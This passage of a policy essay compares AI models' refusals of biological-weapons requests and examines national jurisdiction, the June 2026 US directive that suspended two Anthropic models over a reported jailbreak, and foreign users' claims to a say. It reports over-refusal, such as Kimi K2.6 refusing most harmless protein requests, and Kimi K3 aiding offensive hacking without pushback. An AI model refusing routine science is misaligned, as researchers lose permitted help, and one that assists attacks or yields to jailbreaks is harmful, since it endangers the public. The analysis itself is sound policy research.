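*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) is a broader comparison that separates these kinds of request. It covers 12 American models, six Chinese ones and one European one, all tested in May 2026. The researchers work for the company Applied Scientific Intelligence and had noticed in their own work that some models refused routine biology. Their main set has 141 protein-design requests in groups of three. Each group sets the same task for a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous germ, and a toxin or a protein from a more tightly controlled organism.

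A separate set of 15 requests is more relevant to weapons. Each concerns a high-risk biological target, seeks to increase a harmful property, asks for practical steps, and has no medical or defensive purpose. The researchers did not publish the wording. They put each request to each model five times, for 75 answers per model. A simple program looked for refusal phrases near the start of each answer. It agreed with a panel of AI judges on 97.3 per cent of a sample of 150 answers from the main set.

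| Developer's home | Refused at least 95% | Refused 45–90% | Refused 15% or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Four Claude models, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 (100% each), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (96%) | Nemotron 3 Super (89%), Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite (45%) | GPT-5.4 Mini (11%), Amazon Nova Pro (9%), Llama 3.3 (1%) |
| China | Kimi K2.6 (100%) | GLM-5 (73%), MiniMax M2.7 (72%), Qwen3 Next (48%) | DeepSeek R1 (15%), DeepSeek V3.2 (1%) |
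| EU | None | None | Mistral Large 3 (1%) |

The American models refused 639 of 900 requests (71 per cent), and the Chinese models refused 232 of 450 (52 per cent). But four of the 12 American models are from Anthropic. Without them, the American rate falls to 57 per cent, and the gap shrinks from 19 percentage points to five. The choice of models therefore affects the national averages about as much as nationality seems to.

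Kimi K2.6 refused all 75 of these requests, although it is only one version later than the model that MacCarthy and Schonander describe. The two evaluations used different tests, so their results don't show whether Moonshot improved its safeguards. Kimi K2.6 also refused 91.5 per cent of the requests about harmless human proteins, which suggests that its refusals depended more on the subject than on the danger. Grok 4.20 refused all of the harmful requests and 3 per cent of the harmless ones.

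Applied Scientific Intelligence's online leaderboard, *RefusalBench*, combines the two results in a score, *J = h − b*, where *h* is the share of clearly harmful requests that a model refuses and *b* is the share of harmless requests it refuses. Grok scores 1.00 − 0.03 = 0.97 and Kimi 1.00 − 0.91 = 0.09. GLM-5 scores 0.73, ahead of every Claude model, although it answered about a quarter of the harmful requests. The score gives equal weight to answering a harmful request and refusing a harmless one. That may suit someone choosing a laboratory assistant, but a government worried about a pandemic would give far more weight to the harmful requests a model answers.

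Weidener and colleagues also tested for an effect of the developer's home region and did not find one (*p* = 0.393, so a difference like the one they saw could easily arise by chance). They warn that the test could have missed a moderate effect. The test also used refusals of harmless requests, so it measured whether American models are more overcautious than Asian ones, which has little to do with stopping weapons. All of the prompts concerned biology, so a company could do well on them and still do badly on prompts about nerve agents or missiles.

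NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute recently tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a newer Moonshot model, in a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. According to the assessment, as quoted by Forkast, Kimi K3's safeguards "did not prevent" it from attempting cyber exploitation, and it helped with offensive operations "without pushback". The results are preliminary and have wide margins of error.

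How much a model helps an attacker depends on both its ability and how reliably it refuses. A model that answers everything but gets stuck halfway through an attack may help a criminal less than a stronger model that occasionally fails to refuse. But weaker models improve. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as capable at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February 2026. If open-weight models without effective refusals stay only months behind the leading models, their developers can't rely on weakness as a safeguard for long.

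### Definitions, company effort and open release

Mistral's result suggests that public definitions don't explain the gaps. The French company signed the full EU code, yet its model refused one harmful request in 75. A detailed definition and a signature were not enough to make the model refuse at the time of the test. The test took place about three months before the Commission could enforce the rules, so it doesn't show what the EU definition will achieve.

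Comparing models by home country is also a poor test of the EU definition, because the code applies to American signatories that sell in Europe as well as to Mistral. The size thresholds also don't cover every model in the comparison. Nemotron 3 Super, from the American company Nvidia, probably falls below both, but it refused 89 per cent of the harmful requests. It uses 12 billion of its 120 billion parameters at a time. By the same rule of thumb, with 12 billion as *N*, it would need about 139 trillion tokens of training data to reach the EU's 10²⁵ operations, roughly seven times as many as the mid-sized model above.

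Company effort explains more of the difference in refusals than legal definitions do. Amazon and Anthropic are under the same American laws, but Amazon's models refused 9 per cent of the harmful requests and Anthropic's refused 100 per cent. Weidener and colleagues estimate that, across their main set, the odds of a refusal were about 21 times higher for Anthropic's models than for the others, after adjusting for the task and the level of risk. The uncertainty range is wide, from about 6 to 78, because there are few models to compare. Anthropic's refusals also changed while the EU and Californian definitions stayed the same. Claude Opus 4.6 refused a third of the harmless requests and Opus 4.7 more than three-quarters, while both refused every request in the most dangerous group. On the later Applied Scientific Intelligence leaderboard, Opus 4.8 refused 57 per cent of the harmless requests,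 though two of the three AI judges had changed by then.

Effort also varies within a company. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused all the harmful requests, while its smaller GPT-5.4 Mini refused only 11 per cent. Perhaps OpenAI judged that the smaller model lacked the knowledge to give much uplift. That would fit the EU and Californian rules, which put the heaviest duties on the most capable models, but the refusal figures alone are not enough to confirm that this was the reason.

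The effects of open release and nationality are harder to separate, because the Chinese developers in the comparison mostly publish their models' parameters, as Mistral does, while most of the American models are hosted. The American models allow a partial check, since the open-weight Nemotron refused far more often than Amazon's hosted Nova Pro. Publishing the parameters therefore does not by itself make a model comply with harmful requests. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also finds large differences in capability and risk among the ten most downloaded open-weight models.

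A given refusal rate offers less protection in an open-weight model than in a hosted one, because anyone who downloads the model can remove its refusals. All of Anthropic's refusals in the set of 15 came from filters around the model, and those filters would not come with the parameters if someone published or stole them. Developers of open-weight models may therefore see less point in adding refusals, which could explain part of the gap without any difference in national values.

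A hosted model's safeguards might even limit a foreign rival's model. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3 mostly on answers from Claude, as a White House adviser alleges. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so those answers would contain little about hacking, which could explain Kimi K3's weak hacking results. This hypothesis depends on the allegation being true.

Models' handling of political content gives clearer signs that national rules can shape them. CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. China's 95 per cent refusal test covers political content but not weapons requests. This fits the idea that a definition changes models when officials attach a specific test to it and can delay a product that fails. The evidence is only a correlation, and Moonshot may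 have had commercial reasons too. Still, it suggests that the lack of such tests matters more than whether a definition says "greatly" or "significantly".

### One weapons policy for every country

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish one set of CBRN rules rather than a version for each country. Local law can add to OpenAI's restrictions. It also affects what help Anthropic allows with buying a rifle, but not Anthropic's ban on helping to make a nerve agent. A single rule makes sense for a hosted model because a dangerous answer allowed in one country could reach someone elsewhere through a contact there, and because different rules would require the company to maintain and test several sets of safeguards.

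Biosecurity specialists also favour a common minimum. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test of 542 prompts by 15 experts with doctorates, and 249 of the prompts cover the most dangerous information. SecureBio thinks models should refuse those 249 for everyone and leave the great majority of biology open. When companies make exceptions, they tend to base them more on who the customer is than on the country. Anthropic, for example, has an exception for verified life scientists, so a verified scientist in Denver may get a different answer from an unverified user there but the same answer as a verified scientist in Lyon.

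A model may behave differently across countries and languages even under a single written policy. The Oversight Board's *Prompt Refusal Rates By Model, Material Production Prompts Only* (2026) found that models refused requests to produce political material more often when the request named a country with stricter speech laws. A model might also react to the name of a country in a weapons request, or refuse less reliably in languages its developer tested less. RefusalBench used the same instructions for every model and did not vary the user's country. To check for such differences, researchers would have to send the same harmful requests from accounts in several countries and in several languages, then compare each model's refusals across them.

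## Which government can control a model used worldwide

OpenAI and Anthropic each apply one weapons policy worldwide, so a government that could change such a policy would change the answers people get in every country. A government can also restrict who uses a model. In June 2026 the US government sent Anthropic a letter restricting foreigners' access to two models, and within hours the company switched both off for everyone, including Americans. Many other governments can claim authority over the same models, but most have much less power to enforce it.

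### Use, home and harm

Suppose an attacker in Denver uses a Chinese company's hosted model to plan a nerve-agent attack in Lyon. The United States can claim authority because the attacker used the model there, China because the developer is based there, and France because the harm would occur there. International law recognises versions of all three claims, but a state normally needs another state's consent to enforce its rules on that state's territory.

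The American claim of authority over foreign AI companies resembles ordinary product law. A foreign carmaker must meet American safety standards for the cars it sells in Colorado, and a foreign AI company that takes customers there has also chosen to enter the market. A country where the model is used can apply the same rule to domestic and foreign developers, and it can arrest an attacker.

China's claim is strong because its officials can question the engineers, test the model and stop a release before anyone has used it. As the home state, China can achieve with one order what would otherwise take a separate order from each of 50 host states.

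France has the most at stake because the attack would kill its people. They never used the model, and neither of the other governments is accountable to them. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, an international court accepted a related claim to jurisdiction when it let Turkey prosecute a French officer over a collision on the high seas that killed Turkish sailors. But France could seldom act on its claim before the attack. Afterwards, its prosecutors would have to prove that the model had helped, using evidence held by companies and police in the other two countries.

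### Entering the European and Chinese markets

The EU's AI Act bases its authority mainly on where a model is supplied. It applies to any company, wherever it is based, that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, which means supplying the model there for the first time in the course of business, even free of charge. The Act also covers some AI systems outside the EU whose output is used inside it, but a recital limits this to output intended for use there. The developer in the example did not intend its model's answers to be used in Lyon as a plan for an attack.

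The Commission can fine a company that neglects the duties on large models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the Union market, which may be the stronger threat against a company that has European customers but few European assets. Neither power obliges the company to change what it offers in the United States.

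China's 2023 measures on generative AI also cover public services that foreign companies offer in mainland China. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the internet regulator can have Chinese network operators block it. By January 2024 China had approved more than 40 models for public use, none of them foreign, according to Tempo's *Seberapa Bergantung China Terhadap Teknologi Kecerdasan Buatan Amerika Serikat?*. The same article reports that many Chinese companies and engineers still reached OpenAI's services through virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. Keeping the product off the Chinese market therefore did not stop determined users, who are the ones that matter in a weapons case.

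Framework 1.0 advises developers exporting models from China to assess them against the legal and risk-management requirements of the target market. A Chinese company that followed this advice when offering a model in France would apply the EU's definition of weapons risk there as well as its own government's.

A host state can also bargain by excluding a service from its market. In March 2023, after an order from Italy's data protection authority, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for users in Italy. It restored the service about four weeks later with changes to its privacy notices and age checks. But OpenAI wanted access to the Italian market and could meet Italy's demands fairly easily.

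### When one market's rule spreads

Anu Bradford, a legal scholar at Columbia University, calls the spread of EU rules through global companies the "Brussels effect". It depends partly on the size of the market and partly on whether a company can divide its product between markets. In a simple model, a company can comply with a market's rule either by following it everywhere or by making a separate version for that market. The cost of following it everywhere includes any business the company would lose elsewhere. The company chooses the cheaper option, and stays in the market if that option costs less per year than the profit it expects there.

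Suppose a company's market in one region brings in €500 million a year (*π*). If a rule there requires a human uplift study, following it everywhere might cost €20 million, while running a second model for that region would cost €30 million, so the company would follow the rule everywhere. If the rule instead forbids all discussion of virology, following it worldwide might cost €900 million in lost customers, while filtering answers in that region would cost €100 million, so the company would use the filter. If the region brought in only €5 million a year, the company would leave rather than pay for the filter.

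Rules on how to test a model spread across borders more easily than rules on what it may tell people, because a developer trains and tests the model once but can vary its filters by country. OpenAI's policy, for example, already allows for local law to restrict some answers. Bans on help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons are rules on answers that also spread easily. Almost no legitimate customer wants nerve-agent instructions, so a developer loses little business by refusing to give them in every country.

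Companies sometimes withhold products from a market when they expect the costs to be too high. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold from the EU an upcoming model that handled images as well as text, and blamed unpredictable regulation there. The dispute was mainly about personal data, so it is weak evidence of how companies would react to a weapons rule. But it shows that a company can keep a model out of a market as large as the EU without changing it for users elsewhere.

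### Export control and the foreign user

A developer's home state can restrict foreign users by requiring the developer to get an export licence. Under the American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country, called a "deemed export". An engineer from India who works in San Francisco on a temporary visa is a foreign person under these rules, but a lawful permanent resident is not.

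The Commerce Department normally publishes its controls, but it can impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, effective immediately and without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department has regularly used these "is informed" letters to restrict shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China, on the ground that the buyers might be involved in developing weapons of mass destruction.

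It is hard for a model's developer to check users' nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that a company may have built a model into its coding tools, sales platforms and automated agents, so a foreign employee may send the model a request without logging in to it. The developer sees a request from an American business and has no reliable way to learn who made it.

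### The directive of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5 to trusted partners on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*, reports that Fable's safeguards restricted sensitive topics in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

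On Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign person, in the United States or abroad, could access either model. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had to disable both models for all customers to comply. American citizens therefore lost access too, although the letter did not restrict them. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

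The government was concerned about hacking, not CBRN weapons. Officials believed that someone had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated the jailbreak and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks called the result a working cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said that the flaws the model found were minor and already known, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find them without a jailbreak.

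The letter gave no technical details, so outsiders could not tell which account was right. Some suspected that the order continued the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic. Others thought the company had invited the order by advertising how dangerous the underlying model was. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, attributes this argument to the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus.

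On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The exemption covered the partners' foreign staff and Anthropic's own. More than 100 US companies and federal agencies got access, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). A French engineer at one of those companies could use Mythos 5 again, but the letter did not restore the public's access to Fable 5.

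The government lifted all controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a post in which Lutnick cited a new evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. Anthropic said it would let federal authorities test its frontier models before release, and would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreak severity. The executive order of 2 June had made early access voluntary, but the shutdown gave Anthropic a strong commercial reason to offer it.

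### Whether access is an export

The first letter cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown examines in an article on Mondaq. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. But the letter's licence requirement applied worldwide, including to Canadians and Danes. Mayer Brown calls this use of Section 744.22 unprecedented, though it accepts that public reports of the models' hacking ability gave some factual basis for the concern about foreign intelligence services.

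It is not even clear that someone who types a question and reads the answer has received an export. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the US Commerce Department said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user never sees the model's parameters, architecture or code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

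The government could answer that access lets a rival copy the model through distillation, in which a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If a Chinese company could rebuild much of Fable 5 this way, access would gradually transfer technology. The Harvard essay replies that programmers can sometimes, with great effort, reconstruct the source code of ordinary software from the finished program, yet the deemed-export rule doesn't cover finished programs. The critics have the better argument about ordinary users. The order was easier to justify for foreign employees who work directly with the parameters, since those are the technology itself.

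Rozenshtein suggests that a single answer might be controlled technology even if access to the model is not, because the regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items. This theory matters more for weapons assistance. According to Just Security's analysis of model outputs, frontier models can probably already generate information that falls under American arms and dual-use controls. Detailed steps for producing a controlled toxin could be an example, unless they were already public. But this theory would justify requiring a licence for particular answers, and the June letter covered whole models without mentioning outputs.

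A similar order about nerve agents might have a better legal basis than the one about hacking, because Congress expressly allowed Commerce to send such letters about activity that may involve weapons of mass destruction. Another part of the regulations restricts Americans' "support" for foreign weapons programmes, even when they export nothing. That restriction, however, depends on knowledge or official notice, as does the EU's rule on technical assistance.

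Two Republicans and two Democrats in Congress also questioned the procedure. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter of 18 June, they asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the required public notice process, whether it had tested all models against the same standard, and whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same ability. On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, and a week later the government withdrew it. By then the directive had already worked, because Anthropic had obeyed it within hours despite saying it disagreed. A company's home government can therefore stop a hosted model even when its legal authority is doubtful, if the company won't risk defying it.

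### How foreign governments and users responded

The European Commission had no power to switch the models back on. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said emergency measures must not discriminate against partners, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. France's prime minister, Sebastien Lecornu, announced on 16 June that the civil service would get a tool based on models from the French company Mistral. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called it unwise to rely on a single option, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

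Customers also looked for alternatives. Bergen and Nussbaum report in *Trump's Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies* that the Canadian developer Cohere described a "huge" amount of new interest. Florian Douetteau, who runs the French start-up Dataiku, said that no reasonable company could now depend on a single model from another country.

European researchers quoted by The Decoder disagreed about what would help. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wanted joint investment on the scale of Airbus. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not build a competitor to Mythos, and preferred to secure access through contracts tied to data centre investment and backed by credible trade threats. Röttger's proposal would work sooner because, according to Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, Mistral has fallen far behind and Europe lacks the data centres and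 power to catch up. But a contract with Anthropic would not have helped in June, because the company could not lawfully have honoured it. Only a commitment from the US government, or the fear of retaliation, could have kept the model running in Lyon.

Using this power has disadvantages for the US government. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* argues that the directive damaged Washington's own programme to promote American AI abroad and strengthened ambitions for "AI sovereignty" in many countries. If customers move to Canadian, French or Chinese models, American orders can reach fewer of them. This effect may be small while American models remain the best, since even an offended customer has to compare them with the alternatives.

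### China's draft export controls

China has the same kind of power over its own developers and has begun preparing to use it. In July, Nusca reported in *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (2026) that the Commerce Ministry had discussed limits on overseas access with Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies. On 16 October the ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's export control list. *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a summary published by the law firm Akin on 20 November, still describes the additions as a proposal. Companies must already register certain transfers of these technologies, such as the sale or licensing of a model to a foreign firm.

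Under the draft, a company would need a licence to export the parameters and other core technology of a model that meets any one of three tests. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) lists the tests as 10²⁶ operations of training, two trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, use or safety. No released Chinese model was thought to have reached 10²⁶ operations by 20 October, but four had at least two trillion parameters. These models can meet the parameter test without meeting the training test because they use only some of their parameters at a time. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, as its name indicates, has 2.4 trillion parameters and uses about 95 billion of them for each token. By the rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token (*C ≈ 6ND*), it would need about 175 trillion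 tokens of training data to reach 10²⁶ operations.

The American directive restricted access to models whose parameters never left Anthropic's control. China's draft would do almost the opposite, restricting transfers of parameters but letting foreign customers keep using the models through apps, websites and online services, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. A foreigner could still ask a hosted Chinese model a weapons question. The Chinese controls would mainly protect the country's technology, although the ministry also cites the danger that non-state groups could misuse it to attack infrastructure, defence industries and government systems.

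Unlike the United States in June, China has not cut foreigners off from its models. It could do so quickly, since most leading Chinese developers have their staff and offices in China and already need official approval to operate there.

### After the parameters are public

All these powers weaken once a developer publishes a model's parameters. If the attacker in Denver had run the Chinese model on his own computer, neither China nor the United States could have cut him off through the company, and French prosecutors might have no company records showing what the model had told him. The AI Act applies to the largest open-weight models too, but the Commission would struggle to collect a fine from a Chinese developer with no assets in Europe.

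In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores. Anyone in Italy could still download the model's parameters and run it without using the company's service.

The United States has the same problem with Chinese models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the unpublished federal framework for frontier models relies on voluntary cooperation and expressly leaves open models unrestricted after release. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban Chinese AI Models* reports that US officials have also floated using emergency powers over transactions involving Chinese models, banning the models from government systems and having regulators send warning letters. Such measures could stop an American bank from using Kimi K3, but they would do little to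 stop a terrorist willing to use it illegally.

R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as inventories of goods that officials can track by serial number. Software that anyone can copy has no such chokepoints, but the computers that run it do. At one byte per parameter, a model with two trillion parameters takes up about 2,000 gigabytes, enough to fill the memory of 25 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each. Few individuals own that much equipment, so most would have to rent it from a cloud company. A state can require cloud companies on its territory to check their customers, monitor for misuse or stop offering a particular model.

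Existing rules on computing target larger amounts of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* describes a US rule of 16 November that requires a licence for chips in data centres that give Chinese companies, among others, more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule may slow down a company that wants to train a large model, but someone who wanted to run one for a few weeks would stay far below the limit, which is about 30 times the 25 chips in the example.

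States can also restrict how models are distributed. The American government could order a repository based in the United States, such as Hugging Face, to take a model down, and the EU could press it to block downloads from Europe. This would stop casual users and reduce the number of new copies, but it would work less well against people who already have the file or can get it from a Chinese site. People can also run smaller models on a desktop computer, which avoids the controls on cloud companies.

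The home government has its best chance to control a model before release, when it can still require tests or forbid publication. China's draft rule would give the government a formal way to do this for the country's largest models, but the ministry has promised simpler procedures, including automatic licences, for open-source technology. The draft also exempts technology that is already public. ChinaTalk notes that this gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rule becomes final.

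### Who can stop a model and who can only exclude it

The table shows what each government can do in practice, assuming that the developer of a hosted model obeys orders from its home state. "Stop" means ending a model's use everywhere, and "exclude" means keeping it out of one market.

| Government | Hosted American model | Hosted Chinese model | Open-weight model already released |
|---|---|---|---|
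| United States | Can stop it, though the legal authority is in dispute | Can exclude it | Can restrict hosting and downloads by American companies |
| China | Can exclude it | Can stop it | Can restrict hosting and downloads in China |
| European Union | Can exclude it, and may get it changed worldwide | Can exclude it, with less influence if the company sells little in Europe | Can restrict hosting and downloads in Europe |
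| Small host state, such as Kenya | Can block it, but has little bargaining power | Can block it, but has little bargaining power | Can punish users it catches |
| State where only the harm falls | Neither | Neither | Neither |

The EU is also home to a model developer, Mistral, so France and the Commission could stop a hosted Mistral model much as Washington stopped Fable 5, if they had suitable legal authority. That gives them little control over the models that now worry them most, which come from the United States and China. The United States can stop more of the leading hosted models than any other government, but the June directive was a crude way to control weapons assistance because it switched the models off without changing their refusal rules. To make its own definition of weapons assistance apply in Lyon and Nairobi, Washington would have to write that definition into a licence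 or a law, and Anthropic would have to build it into the model.

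## Whether a national definition can be legitimate for users abroad

A vaccine researcher in Nairobi works on Rift Valley fever, a mosquito-borne virus that kills livestock and sometimes people in East Africa. The weakened strain she hopes to turn into a vaccine grows poorly in her cultures, so she asks a hosted American model what to change. The model refuses. Its developer signed the EU code, decided that helping to grow this virus would exceed its own risk tier for CBRN weapons, and applied the same filter in every country. Kenya did not help write the texts behind the refusal, and nobody asked its parliament, its health ministry or the researcher where the tier should begin.

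Philosophers disagree about who is entitled to a say in a rule, and if some of them are right, the researcher has no grounds for complaint. Most of these philosophers were writing about borders, voting or international institutions, so their arguments need some adjustment before they apply to a chatbot's refusal.

### A say for those whom a law coerces

Arash Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, argues that a democratic state may not control its borders without consulting foreigners. He relies on what other philosophers call the all-subjected principle:

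1. A state may coerce people only if it justifies the coercion democratically to all of them, which includes letting them take part in the decision.
2. Border controls subject foreigners as well as citizens to coercion.
3. Foreigners are therefore entitled to a say in border controls.

The first premise depends on the value of autonomy. Following the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, Abizadeh holds that an autonomous person can form plans, has an adequate range of valuable options, and is independent of other people's will. Coercion always damages independence, even when it leaves plenty of good options. A slave whose master gives him a comfortable life but would beat him for leaving is still subject to the master's will.

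Someone can be subject to coercion without ever feeling it. On Abizadeh's account, a Zambian who has never wanted to visit the United States is subject to American border law, because American agents may use force against him if he tries to cross the border. So the researcher could be subject to coercion even without any wish to build a weapon.

It matters that nobody threatens the Kenyan user with force. The developer is subject to the EU's AI Act and can be fined under it, so it has a claim to be heard, which it has used. But no European official may arrest a Kenyan for asking a question, so the second premise is false in her case. The person in Chengdu is in a different position, because a Chinese provider may have to report his request to authorities who can detain him. Abizadeh considers only coercion because that is enough for his argument about borders, and he doesn't claim that it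 is the only kind of power that needs justifying.

David Miller would ask for even less. His *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive* (2010) distinguishes coercion from prevention and argues that prevention need not undermine autonomy. Prevention, as Mendoza explains in *Crimmigration and the Ethics of Migration* (2020), stops people from doing one specific thing and leaves their other options open. The blog post *Coercion, Prevention and the Nature of Autonomy* (2010) gives the example of a refused marriage proposal, after which the suitor can still marry someone else.

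In *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion*, a reply to Miller, Abizadeh (2010) objects that such examples leave out what makes states special. In one of Miller's examples, Jane tells Peter that she won't join him if he picks a certain Thai restaurant. Abizadeh agrees that this isn't coercion, but argues that Jane would plainly be coercing Peter if she threatened to kill or imprison him for going there, even though he could still eat anywhere else. He adds that the law against murder is also merely preventive, and that if preventive laws needed no democratic justification, neither would much of the criminal code.

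Abizadeh's argument is stronger in this exchange, at least for laws that a state enforces with police and prisons. But it doesn't help the researcher, because the filter's refusal is more like Jane's in the original example, where she only declines to come along.

### Whether a refusal is a command

A command tells someone what to do and implies that she must do it. The model's refusal does neither, and the researcher may still grow the virus, ask a colleague in Pretoria or search the journals. The EU commands only the developer, which then withholds a service from her. Anthropic's usage policy does command users, but the usual penalty for disobeying it is a closed account.

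Withholding a service can be an exercise of power. In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2025), the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that companies whose software mediates between people govern them by shaping what they can do, often without ordering them to do anything. He thinks such companies need to justify what their power is for, how they use it, and why they should be the ones to have it. If Lazar is right, a user abroad who is refused help can ask for a justification even though nobody has given her an order.

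Whether a user abroad should question the developer or a government about a refusal depends on what the developer would have done without the law. If it would have refused anyway, out of caution or to protect its reputation, the EU's AI Act made no difference to her. If it refused only because of the Act, European officials removed an option she would otherwise have had.

The number of providers also matters. Miller and Abizadeh agree that prevention invades autonomy if it leaves a person without an adequate range of valuable options. Suppose five companies each refuse 70 per cent of borderline requests like hers. If they decide independently, the chance that all five refuse a given request is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. If a shared definition leads them all to use the same filter, the chance is 70 per cent, the same as with a single provider.

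At present the researcher has alternatives. Some models in the RefusalBench tests refused almost none of the harmful requests, and she could run an open-weight model in her own laboratory if she had the equipment. Raz's condition also concerns the options a person has over a whole life, and a researcher who has to solve one problem without a chatbot still has her career.

This could change if AI models became as necessary to a laboratory as electricity and every good model applied the same rule. *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders*, a critique of Abizadeh, argues that state coercion requires democratic legitimation only for people subject to it involuntarily and indefinitely. A user who can switch to another model next week meets neither condition, but one who would get the same refusal everywhere for the rest of her working life arguably meets both. The more effective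 a common definition is, the stronger the claim of outsiders to a say in it. This is a problem for anyone who wants to close the gaps between the European, American and Chinese texts without involving other countries.

### A say for everyone whose interests are affected

Robert Goodin thinks we should start from people's interests rather than from coercion. He argues that we govern ourselves together with other people because our choices affect one another's interests. Since those effects don't stop at borders, everyone whose interests a decision may affect should have a say in it. Philosophers call this the all-affected principle.

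An online summary of Goodin's 2007 article *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* gives the example of a fishing quota that binds only one country's fishermen but affects everyone else who fishes the same stock. Similarly, a weapons threshold binds a few developers but affects the researcher, the farmers whose cattle she hopes to protect, and anyone an attacker might infect.

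In *Democratically Binding*, Goodin (2011) defends a version of the principle that gives a vote to everyone who would probably be affected by "any possible decision arising out of any possible agenda". He includes merely possible decisions because nobody could otherwise draw up a list of voters. Whether a threshold affects the researcher depends on where the voters set it, so nobody can identify the people it affects before the vote. The natural result is that everyone in the world votes on everything. Goodin accepts this as an ideal, but he doubts that it is politically possible and suspects that it might not even be desirable yet, given how little people care about distant strangers.

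In *Controlling Immigration in the Name of Self-Determination*, Miller rejects the principle because a strong interest doesn't amount to a right. He imagines owning woodland purely as an investment. His neighbour, a keen ecologist, cares far more about the trees but isn't entitled to come in and thin them. Similarly, applicants whom Oxford turns down don't get a vote on its admissions policy, even though rejection may change their lives.

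The university comparison fits weapons thresholds less well than it fits immigration. Oxford selects students to suit its own purposes, and rejected applicants can study elsewhere. But public authorities defend weapons thresholds largely as protection for everyone in the world, so they can hardly dismiss what people in other countries think of those thresholds.

Miller's own theory also gives Kenya some grounds to object. He values self-determination, meaning a people's control over its common life, but accepts that human rights and other peoples' equally strong claims to self-determination limit it. The EU may decide what companies sell in Lyon, while Kenya may decide how its laboratories handle dangerous viruses. When a developer applies a European threshold in both places, the European decision has effects in Nairobi that no Kenyan institution approved. *Extraterritoriality's Empire* argues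 similarly that, under international law, making laws for people abroad violates their right to self-determination if it subjects them to norms they have not freely endorsed.

European officials could reply that they made no law for Kenya and that the developer chose to use one filter everywhere. This is a fair legal defence, but a weaker moral one for politicians who want their rules to spread, because people are responsible for the effects they intend. Governor Newsom, for example, openly wanted California's SB 53 to spread.

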